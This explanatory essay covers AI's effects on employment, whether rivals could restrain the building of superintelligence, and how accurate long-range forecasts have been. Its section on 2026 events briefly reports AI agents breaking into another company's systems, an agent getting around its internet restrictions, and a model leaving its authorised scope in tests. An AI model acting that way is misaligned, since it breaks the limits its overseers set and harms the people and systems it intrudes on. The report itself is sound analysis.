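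The argument that AI is different doesn't depend on this fallacy. Even if people will always want more things done, a new task creates a job for a person only if a person can do it more cheaply than a machine. A tractor could plough a field but couldn't type a letter, whereas AI that matched people at everything, with robots for the physical work, could take on each new task as soon as somebody thought of it.

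The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983. Railways increased demand for horses for most of the nineteenth century, because horses carried goods to and from stations. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s. Then tractors and lorries took over their remaining tasks, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

Leontief's comparison of workers to horses shows that nothing in economics guarantees a worker a new kind of job. It is misleading about poverty, because people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make the machines and vote to tax the machines. If demand for human labour collapsed, people as a whole could still be rich, but those who had only their wages would depend on the machines' owners or the government.

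### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

The usual reply is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the better country can't make everything at once. Noah Smith applied this to AI in 2024, arguing that people could keep well-paid jobs as long as computing power was scarce.

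Suppose a company earns $1,000 from each hour of computing it uses for drug research, and AI needs six minutes of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work. Using AI for the bookkeeping would then cost the company $100 in lost research earnings, so it would rather hire a bookkeeper at any wage below $100 an hour, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

Now suppose chips become so plentiful that another hour of computing earns only $10. The most the company will pay the bookkeeper then falls to $1 an hour. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping and can still find work, but the principle doesn't guarantee that people's work will pay enough to live on. The bookkeeper can't live on $1 an hour unless food and housing have become cheap too.

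Wages can also fall because people and machines need the same scarce resources. Horses needed pasture, and farmers stopped breeding them once a horse's work was worth less than its feed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that a fixed supply of scarce inputs, such as land, may make a fall in wages worse.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on growth is among the lowest, and Pascual Restrepo developed the framework that most economists now use for automation. They divide production into tasks and ask who or what does each one. In the simplest version, the average wage is

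w = s × Y / L,

where s is the share of tasks (by value) that people do, Y is total output and L is the number of workers.

Automation lowers labor's share of income (s), which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also raises output (Y), which they call the productivity effect. If s falls from 0.60 to 0.54, wages rise only if output grows by more than 11%. The worst technology for workers is therefore one that is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it takes their work and adds little output.

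New tasks raise s again. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But new tasks don't appear at a fixed rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly offset displacement in the four decades after 1947, but that displacement has since sped up while new tasks have appeared more slowly.

In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks vary in complexity and machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. Wages may keep rising if there are always enough tasks beyond the machines, but they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and machines reach it. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, so anyone who relies on new tasks to protect wages forever is assuming that AGI in this sense won't arrive.

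### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens if it does. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is now the human labour spent on that task, Q is the computing power spent on it, and α is how much computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour.

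He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics.

Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If people alone did one kind of bottleneck work, its output would stay fixed while the output of everything else kept growing, so it would become profitable to shift computing power to that work. For the same reason, Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage doesn't reserve any bottleneck work for people. When one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their prices.

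Once that happens, the wage for work that machines also do settles at

W = A × C,

where A is the extra output from one more unit of computing power and C is how much computing power it would take to replace the worker in the most demanding task that the worker can do. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this limit, because otherwise companies would automate those jobs too. Output keeps growing with computing power while wages level off, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

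Restrepo's own figures suggest this could take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. Computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would match the brains in roughly 20 to 40 years. Even then, labour could receive up to half of all income. The date would be earlier if computing grows faster, or if AI needs fewer operations than a brain does.

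Restrepo also argues that total wages would never be lower than before AGI, because in a competitive economy, any group of workers who could earn more by trading among themselves without AI would already be doing so. This guarantee applies only to the total, so an individual translator's pay could still halve. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A group that wanted to live without AI would need land and energy, and automated companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts this exception but expects it to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of such inputs.

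Two other papers identify work that people might keep. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points to physical tasks, which machines have often found harder than reasoning. If computing power has a ceiling, people can stay employed in these tasks just because automating them is very expensive. If computing power grows without limit, people stay employed only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, which is much harder to believe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI has done. That describes present-day AI well, but this bottleneck protects jobs only as long as people check the work better than another AI would.

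### Keynes's 15 hours and Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which he expected to be temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might work 15 hours a week. With four years to go, incomes in Britain and the United States have grown about as much as he expected, but a full-time job still takes most people 35 to 40 hours a week. People mostly took the gains as more goods and services, which required work to produce, rather than as free time.

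Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford reported in 2013 that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, which is the best-known modern figure. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations, using features such as how much manual dexterity, originality and persuasion each one required. "High risk" meant that the model's estimated probability of computerisation was above 70%.

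Frey and Osborne described what machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance, and they left out new jobs. Many people nonetheless repeated the number as a forecast of unemployment. That forecast has done badly so far, as American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to almost 160 million in 2025.

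Growing employment can't refute a claim about technical potential, but the ranking of occupations is easier to test, and it has held up poorly. The model gave accountants a 94% chance of automation and both writers and developers of application software about 4%, but language models turned out to be very good at writing and programming. A 2016 study for the OECD looked at the tasks individual workers do and estimated a much lower total, 9%, because most people in "high-risk" occupations spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate.

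Similar figures still circulate. *From AI boom to economic bust*, in The Korea Times, reports that an Oxford research group considers up to 50% of British and American jobs vulnerable to automation. Like Frey and Osborne's "high risk," "vulnerable" is not a forecast of job losses.

### Young workers and the 19% gap

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

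Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

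Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew about 4%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, as we would expect if AI were a cause.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI explains the employment gap between the occupations most and least exposed to it. When they allow for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap halves, from 18% to 9%. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, and the end of that boom accounts for 13 of the 30 percentage points they have since lost relative to the least exposed. The comparison with national data worries me most. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 percentage points in ADP's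 payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, where the true gap could easily have been zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms, so the true national effect is probably smaller than 19%.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Most jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.77 between a job's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work. They argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does, because beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely.

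Lambert and Schindler's data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compare occupations such as carpentry, which few people can do remotely, with ones such as financial analysis. Separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the two researchers include both in one model, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often cannot be distinguished from zero.

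The timing supports their case, because Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A working paper by Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), also finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

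But in the payroll records, allowing for remote work reduces the 18% gap only to about 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online professional profiles and job advertisements. When two causes affect nearly the same occupations, small differences in measurement can change which one appears responsible. However, Lambert and Schindler's simulations suggest that measurement errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result.

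The payroll gap kept widening into 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end and long after the shift to remote work. Remote work may therefore explain much of the early decline, while AI may explain a growing part of the later decline. Remote work may also have added to AI's effect. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work turned junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which are easier to automate.

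### Graduates, and young workers outside the United States

If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for this using the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 didn't spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included those who wanted a job but weren't searching was nearly two percentage points higher, but it hadn't risen significantly either.

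OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites New York Fed figures that put unemployment in June at 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers. The gap alone doesn't show why the rate is higher for recent graduates.

Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find a programming job may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. In the payroll sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell only about 2%.

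Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen 14% since late 2022, according to figures the ifo Institute published on 9 November. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) cites these figures alongside a study of all 27 EU member states by Eurofound, an EU agency, which found no disproportionate effect on the young. In Canada, the pattern is the opposite of what displacement by AI would produce. The hiring rate for young people fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs AI could most easily replace, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

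### More firms, more code, few lost jobs

Many companies still don't use AI. In Census Bureau figures released on 22 October 2026, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, warns that the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. The jump between the old and new figures comes largely from this change in wording.

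Firms can also use AI without replacing people with it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

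AI has advanced furthest in programming, but even there much of the gain does not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The gap between the first two figures would make sense if coding used to take a little over a third of the time needed for a release and the rest of the work has not sped up. Someone still has to decide what to build and test whether it works. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that demand for new software is also a limit.

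Even so, some companies seem to need fewer beginners. Wiener Zeitung's *Arbeitsmarkt wird für Berufseinsteiger:innen immer härter* describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which found 1.5 million fewer American knowledge-work positions in August than expected from past patterns. IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究：AI 最先冲击年轻劳动者* reports that junior staff have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires since early 2025. Anthropic admits that it is an unusual company, but it is also one of the heaviest users of AI, so its hiring may be an early sign of what other software firms will do.

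### Today's data and much stronger AI

Labour statistics can test claims about the present. Anyone who predicted that AI would have eliminated most office jobs by 2026 was wrong, and if the executives in Yotzov's survey are right, the losses will still be small in 2029. But these statistics can't show that people will remain employed once AI can do whole jobs. The number of horses in America was still rising in 1910, decades after the steam engine had taken over long-distance transport, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the later collapse in their numbers.

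High wages can be similarly misleading in Restrepo's model. If automation depends on better algorithms and computing power is already plentiful, wages in an occupation can stay high until AI masters its last task, then drop suddenly. Until then, high pay shows only that the last task is still scarce.

The decline in employment among young workers is also a poor guide to what happens next. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and complements knowledge they gain from experience. If so, demand for experienced workers could grow for years while beginners struggle. But that growth could end abruptly if AI learned to do what experienced workers do.

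Programming is an example of how much pay can depend on the part of a job that AI can't yet do. According to Todd's figures, AI agents already do short coding tasks for about a hundredth of what a person would charge, but companies keep paying programmers because they need someone to choose the tasks and answer for the results. If AI could do that just as cheaply, Restrepo's limit on the wage would be a small fraction of today's pay, and the change would appear in employment figures only after it had happened.

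## Could people decide not to build superintelligence?

Forecasts of explosive growth and vanishing jobs assume that people will keep building more capable AI, but people could probably delay superintelligence for years while building it still takes enormous data centres. Preventing it permanently would be much harder, and no past case is similar enough to show whether people could. Societies have held back some tempting technologies, but many who call superintelligence inevitable are certain that people will keep building AI, because any company or country that stopped would lose to one that didn't. Whether competitors race, however, depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence would be.

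### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted that superhuman machines might prove impossible, for instance if brains are far more powerful than they look. But he thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, even if every government was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that the economic, military or even artistic advantage from every advance in automation is so great that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

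Vinge's argument requires a rival who wants the advantage enough to accept the danger and is able to evade the law. If every government shared the fear, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a group that no government could find. How likely either is depends on what it takes to build a superintelligence, which Vinge did not discuss in this passage. He also allowed that people could still influence how the singularity begins, since they would be the ones to start it.

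Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion that halving the pace of AI would delay an intelligence explosion by only two to five years. He adds that AI safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion came.

But slowing and stopping differ only in degree. If AI progress slowed to a tenth of its present speed, an intelligence explosion due in five years would take fifty. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. Even Smith's extra five years would be longer than the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

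### Mechanize and the inventions that came twice

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and human decisions change little except the timing. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

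Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and his colleagues quote, considered this the normal pattern in science and thought that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation.

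Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, so if one company gave up on superintelligence, another would probably continue. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could stop all of them. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently invented the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886, but no government was trying to stop them. The historical record is also biased, because inventions that people decided not to pursue leave few traces.

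Useful inventions don't always appear as soon as they become possible. Barnett and his colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after enough computing power became available. Grace gives penicillin as an example of a longer delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

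Other critics object to the determinism itself. Kulveit argues that it ignores that humanity may get better at acting together. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago thinks people can choose which technologies to develop first, even if they can't stop progress altogether.

Barnett and his colleagues make a more careful claim about when restraint fails. They say nuclear power is easy to limit because coal and gas do much the same job, so the real test is whether people can hold back a technology that has no substitute and brings a quick, overwhelming advantage. Grace's list of technologies that people have held back includes vaccines, genetically modified food and human cloning. Many of her examples are compatible with Barnett's claim, because people slowed those technologies without abandoning them, or because the benefits were small or distant.

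### How many companies could build it?

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti asks how something so centralised could be inevitable. By his count, only two companies are at the frontier. They are in the same city, hire each other's researchers and adopt the same methods at about the same time. Only the United States and China are in the race. Two companies is probably too low a count, since Google, Meta and several Chinese companies also train large models, but a regulator would still have only a short list of companies to oversee.

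This concentration may not last. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $55 million in five years, even if chips don't improve. A ban that covered only the largest data centres would then miss many runs that could produce the same AI.

A ban would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need large computers to test their ideas. But algorithms would still improve, so people who want to prevent superintelligence permanently can't assume it will remain as expensive to build as it would be today.

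### Nuclear weapons, edited embryos and encryption

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent, and both sides cite them. Barnett and his colleagues stress that many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread. Borretti points out that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia, which have none, once wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later, nine do.

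Nuclear weapons programs are expensive and hard to hide, which helped limit their spread. A country needs large plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. Inspectors and satellites can often detect these plants, and seismometers pick up test explosions. Many countries also had a powerful ally to protect them, so they had less reason to build their own bombs.

But the treaties came too late to prevent the first weapons, and the United States passed up at least one chance to stop because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and by 1955 both countries had tested a hydrogen bomb. Keeping nuclear weapons to nine countries was a great achievement, but a similar limit on superintelligence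 would achieve very little if its owners could not control it.

Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child can pass on. A well-equipped fertility clinic can afford it, and it is easy to hide before a birth. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace notes that many countries have held back genetic changes to humans without explicitly agreeing to do so, even though such changes might make them more competitive.

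However, the temptation is small. Couples can usually avoid passing on a serious inherited disease by testing embryos instead. A country that wanted smarter citizens would have to wait decades for the children to grow up, a point Barnett and his colleagues make about cloning. It has also been enough to keep the practice rare, because one illegal experiment doesn't endanger everybody.

Encryption is a case where restraint failed. In the early 1990s the American government classified strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode messages. But anyone could easily copy the software, and supporters of one program printed its code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan. Businesses also wanted encryption to protect payments on the internet. By 2000 the government had abandoned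 the chip and most of the export controls.

| Technology | Cost | Visibility | Temptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Billions of dollars | Plants and tests are hard to hide | High for a threatened country | Nine countries have them |
| Germline editing | Within reach of a clinic | Low before a birth | Low, with a payoff decades away | Very few known births |
| Strong encryption | Almost nothing to copy | Very low | High and immediate | Controls failed |
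| Superintelligence | Many billions now, probably falling | Data centres are visible, but what they run is not | Enormous if people can control it | Unknown |

Training a frontier model looks more like building a bomb than copying software. But a trained model is a file, and a thief can copy it much as people copied encryption programs. Restraint would therefore have to work before or during training.

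The temptation to build superintelligence is the hardest factor to assess. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a superintelligence might not do what its owner wants. Grace argues that no deep economic force pushes people to build a machine that would probably destroy them. They might still build it by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger.

### When is a race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Conitzer (2026) shows in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that whether AI development is such a game, as people often assume, depends on how dangerous the AI is.

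Suppose two companies must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains 1, but its project causes expected damage r to each company. Conitzer works out one case where the damage from two projects adds up fully and another where the second project adds none, and thinks the truth probably lies in between. If the second project adds half as much damage as the first, each company's payoffs are as follows.

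| Outcome | Payoff | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 1.5r | 0.25 | −0.2 | −1.25 | −2.75 |
| Only this company starts | 1 − r | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Only the rival starts | −r | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 0.5, both companies start and both gain. At 0.8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by starting, whatever its rival does, so both start, and each ends up with −0.2 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had started.

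At 1.5 it becomes a coordination game, in which each company does best by copying its rival. If the rival starts, starting too gives a company −1.25 rather than −1.5. If the rival holds back, starting gives −0.5 rather than 0. A promise not to start is much easier to keep here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither company gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps it. At 2.5 each company does better by holding back, even if its rival starts.

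Suppose each company would lose ten times as much in a disaster as it hopes to gain. Then an r of 0.8 corresponds to an 8% chance of disaster, 1.5 to 15% and 2.5 to 25%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but people whose estimates of the danger differ by only a few percentage points may face different games.

The two sides may also disagree about r. If one company believes r is 0.8 and its rival believes it is 1.5, the first will start whatever its rival does, and the second will follow, though it would have preferred that neither start. If the second company believes r is 2.5, it will stay out, but the first will start anyway. Voluntary restraint therefore requires convincing the most optimistic company able to build the machine, and if that fails, a government has to stop it.

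Conitzer compares the coordination game to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well do the same, because the whole house will burn anyway. He thinks the most plausible reason they would both light candles is habit, because they always lit small candles before only large ones were available. AI companies are similarly used to racing with less dangerous systems.

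Racing is much more attractive in another of Grace's games. A company loses 1 by building, everyone loses 10 in a disaster, and a company that builds alone and avoids disaster takes 10 from its rival. If p is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 9 − 20p. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45% and a coordination game when p is between 45% and 90%. Companies accept such large risks because they lose as much if their rival wins the race as they would in a disaster. An official who considers a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction will reason the same way.

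### Could rivals slow down together?

Companies can also choose how fast to develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that care only about their profits and adjust their speed continuously, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. In the model, whenever the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

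In the model, only racing is stable when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, where pacing means that the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Selfish companies can therefore restrain themselves without a government. This answers Vinge's argument from competition but not Smith's argument about dates, because AI in the model keeps improving as fast as safety allows.

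Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company was progressing, which suggests this matters in practice.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two countries. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and find that a moratorium serves both countries' interests if both think losing control would be bad enough. Pausing is hardest when the countries are nearly level, because cutting corners could then decide the race. If one is well ahead, the leader may pause while the other races to overtake it.

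Their paper is not peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But they acknowledge that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, and that a pause could be in every country's interest and still fail because nobody can verify it.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the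 model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

A leading company therefore stopped valuable work more than once without waiting for its rivals to agree. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But OpenAI stopped to improve its safeguards and did not give up on more capable AI. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

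On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies.

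ETV Bharat points out that Amodei made his appeal while METR was still studying his company's acceleration. He may well be sincere. A company that would like everyone to slow down can still think it should go fast until the others slow down. Both sides behave this way in a prisoner's dilemma and in the bad outcome of a coordination game.

Governments did less. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Neither agreement limits how capable AI may become, but they could help later because rivals who want to coordinate need a way to talk and to check each other's claims.

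Some American politicians want to go much further. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. In November, Meta's Alexandr Wang urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path, but the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that he did not say Meta would slow down or stop.

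Vinge predicted that progress toward superintelligence would continue even if every government was terrified of it. The events of 2026 are not a test of this prediction, because the American government, at least, was not terrified. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

### Does believing it help to make it true?

Fisher and Severini suggest that belief in inevitability could be self-fulfilling, and the race game shows when this could happen. Suppose r is 1.5 and a company thinks its rival will start with probability q. The company's average payoff is −0.5 − 0.75q if it starts and −1.5q if it holds back, so it does better by starting if q is above two thirds.

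If a speech about inevitability raises q from one half to three quarters, the company changes its mind and starts. The rival hears the same speech and also starts, so the prediction comes true although both would have preferred to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speech makes no difference, because each company would start anyway. When r is 2.5, neither company starts, whatever it expects the other to do. Belief in inevitability is therefore self-fulfilling only between these two cases, but the real situation may fall in that range.

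Beliefs about the technology can have a similar effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two countries are more likely to race when they are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, because a country with a clear lead can then count on winning. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause more attractive to both.

The belief also affects which policies people consider. Borretti thinks it leads people who worry about AI to look for ways to live safely with superintelligence instead of trying to prevent it. *Shells and peripherals* quotes a broader complaint from the historian Leo Marx, who wrote in 2010 that treating technology as a force of its own "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations".

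People who say that trying to stop superintelligence is useless sometimes have a reason to want others to believe it. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If the essay is right, those engineers can change only the timing. But if the timing matters enough to hire people to speed things up, it also matters enough for others to try to slow them down.

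## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Few people have checked the accuracy of forecasts that reach decades ahead. In the checks that exist, between 3% and nearly 50% of a futurist's predictions came true, depending on the futurist and on how strictly the checker read the wording. The first AI researchers promised far too much. Since about 2021, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated how much AI would improve over the following year or two, and many now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did before.

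### Calibration and the Brier score

Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, since giving an event a 70% chance isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. One test is calibration, or how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the events she rates at 80% will happen.

The usual overall measure is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

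(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance and eight of them happen, she scores 0.04 on each of those eight and 0.64 on each of the other two. Her average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. She would have had a worse score, 0.20, if she had claimed to be certain of all ten or had said only 60%, so she does best by stating what she believes.

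Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Another forecaster who can tell wetter days from drier ones, and says 80% or 20% with equally good calibration, gets a Brier score of 0.16 instead of 0.25 (lower is better).

### Why so few long-range forecasts get a score

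Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for past forecasts of ten years or more that his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, could learn from. He found very little he could use, often because the forecasts were too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but nobody can say whether a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else would count. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check against the true figure of about 6.1 billion.

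Forecasters also rarely wrote down how confident they were, which makes their results hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is respectable at 50% confidence but poor at 90%. They usually didn't compare their forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the existing trend, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. They also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them.

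### Tetlock's experts after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by having experts give numerical probabilities for precise political and economic questions. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts over 20 years. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes a typical question, in which the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

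Specialists in the study struggled to beat both well-informed people from other fields and a rule that simply extended past rates of change. But most of the questions covered no more than the next five years, so the study couldn't establish that longer forecasts are hopeless. People often summarise the result as showing that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

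Tetlock also asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to look up to 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power. The second group also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could finally score the forecasts. The table averages the results across forecasts of 5, 10 and 25 years.

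| Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Always quoting the true average frequency | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |
| Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |

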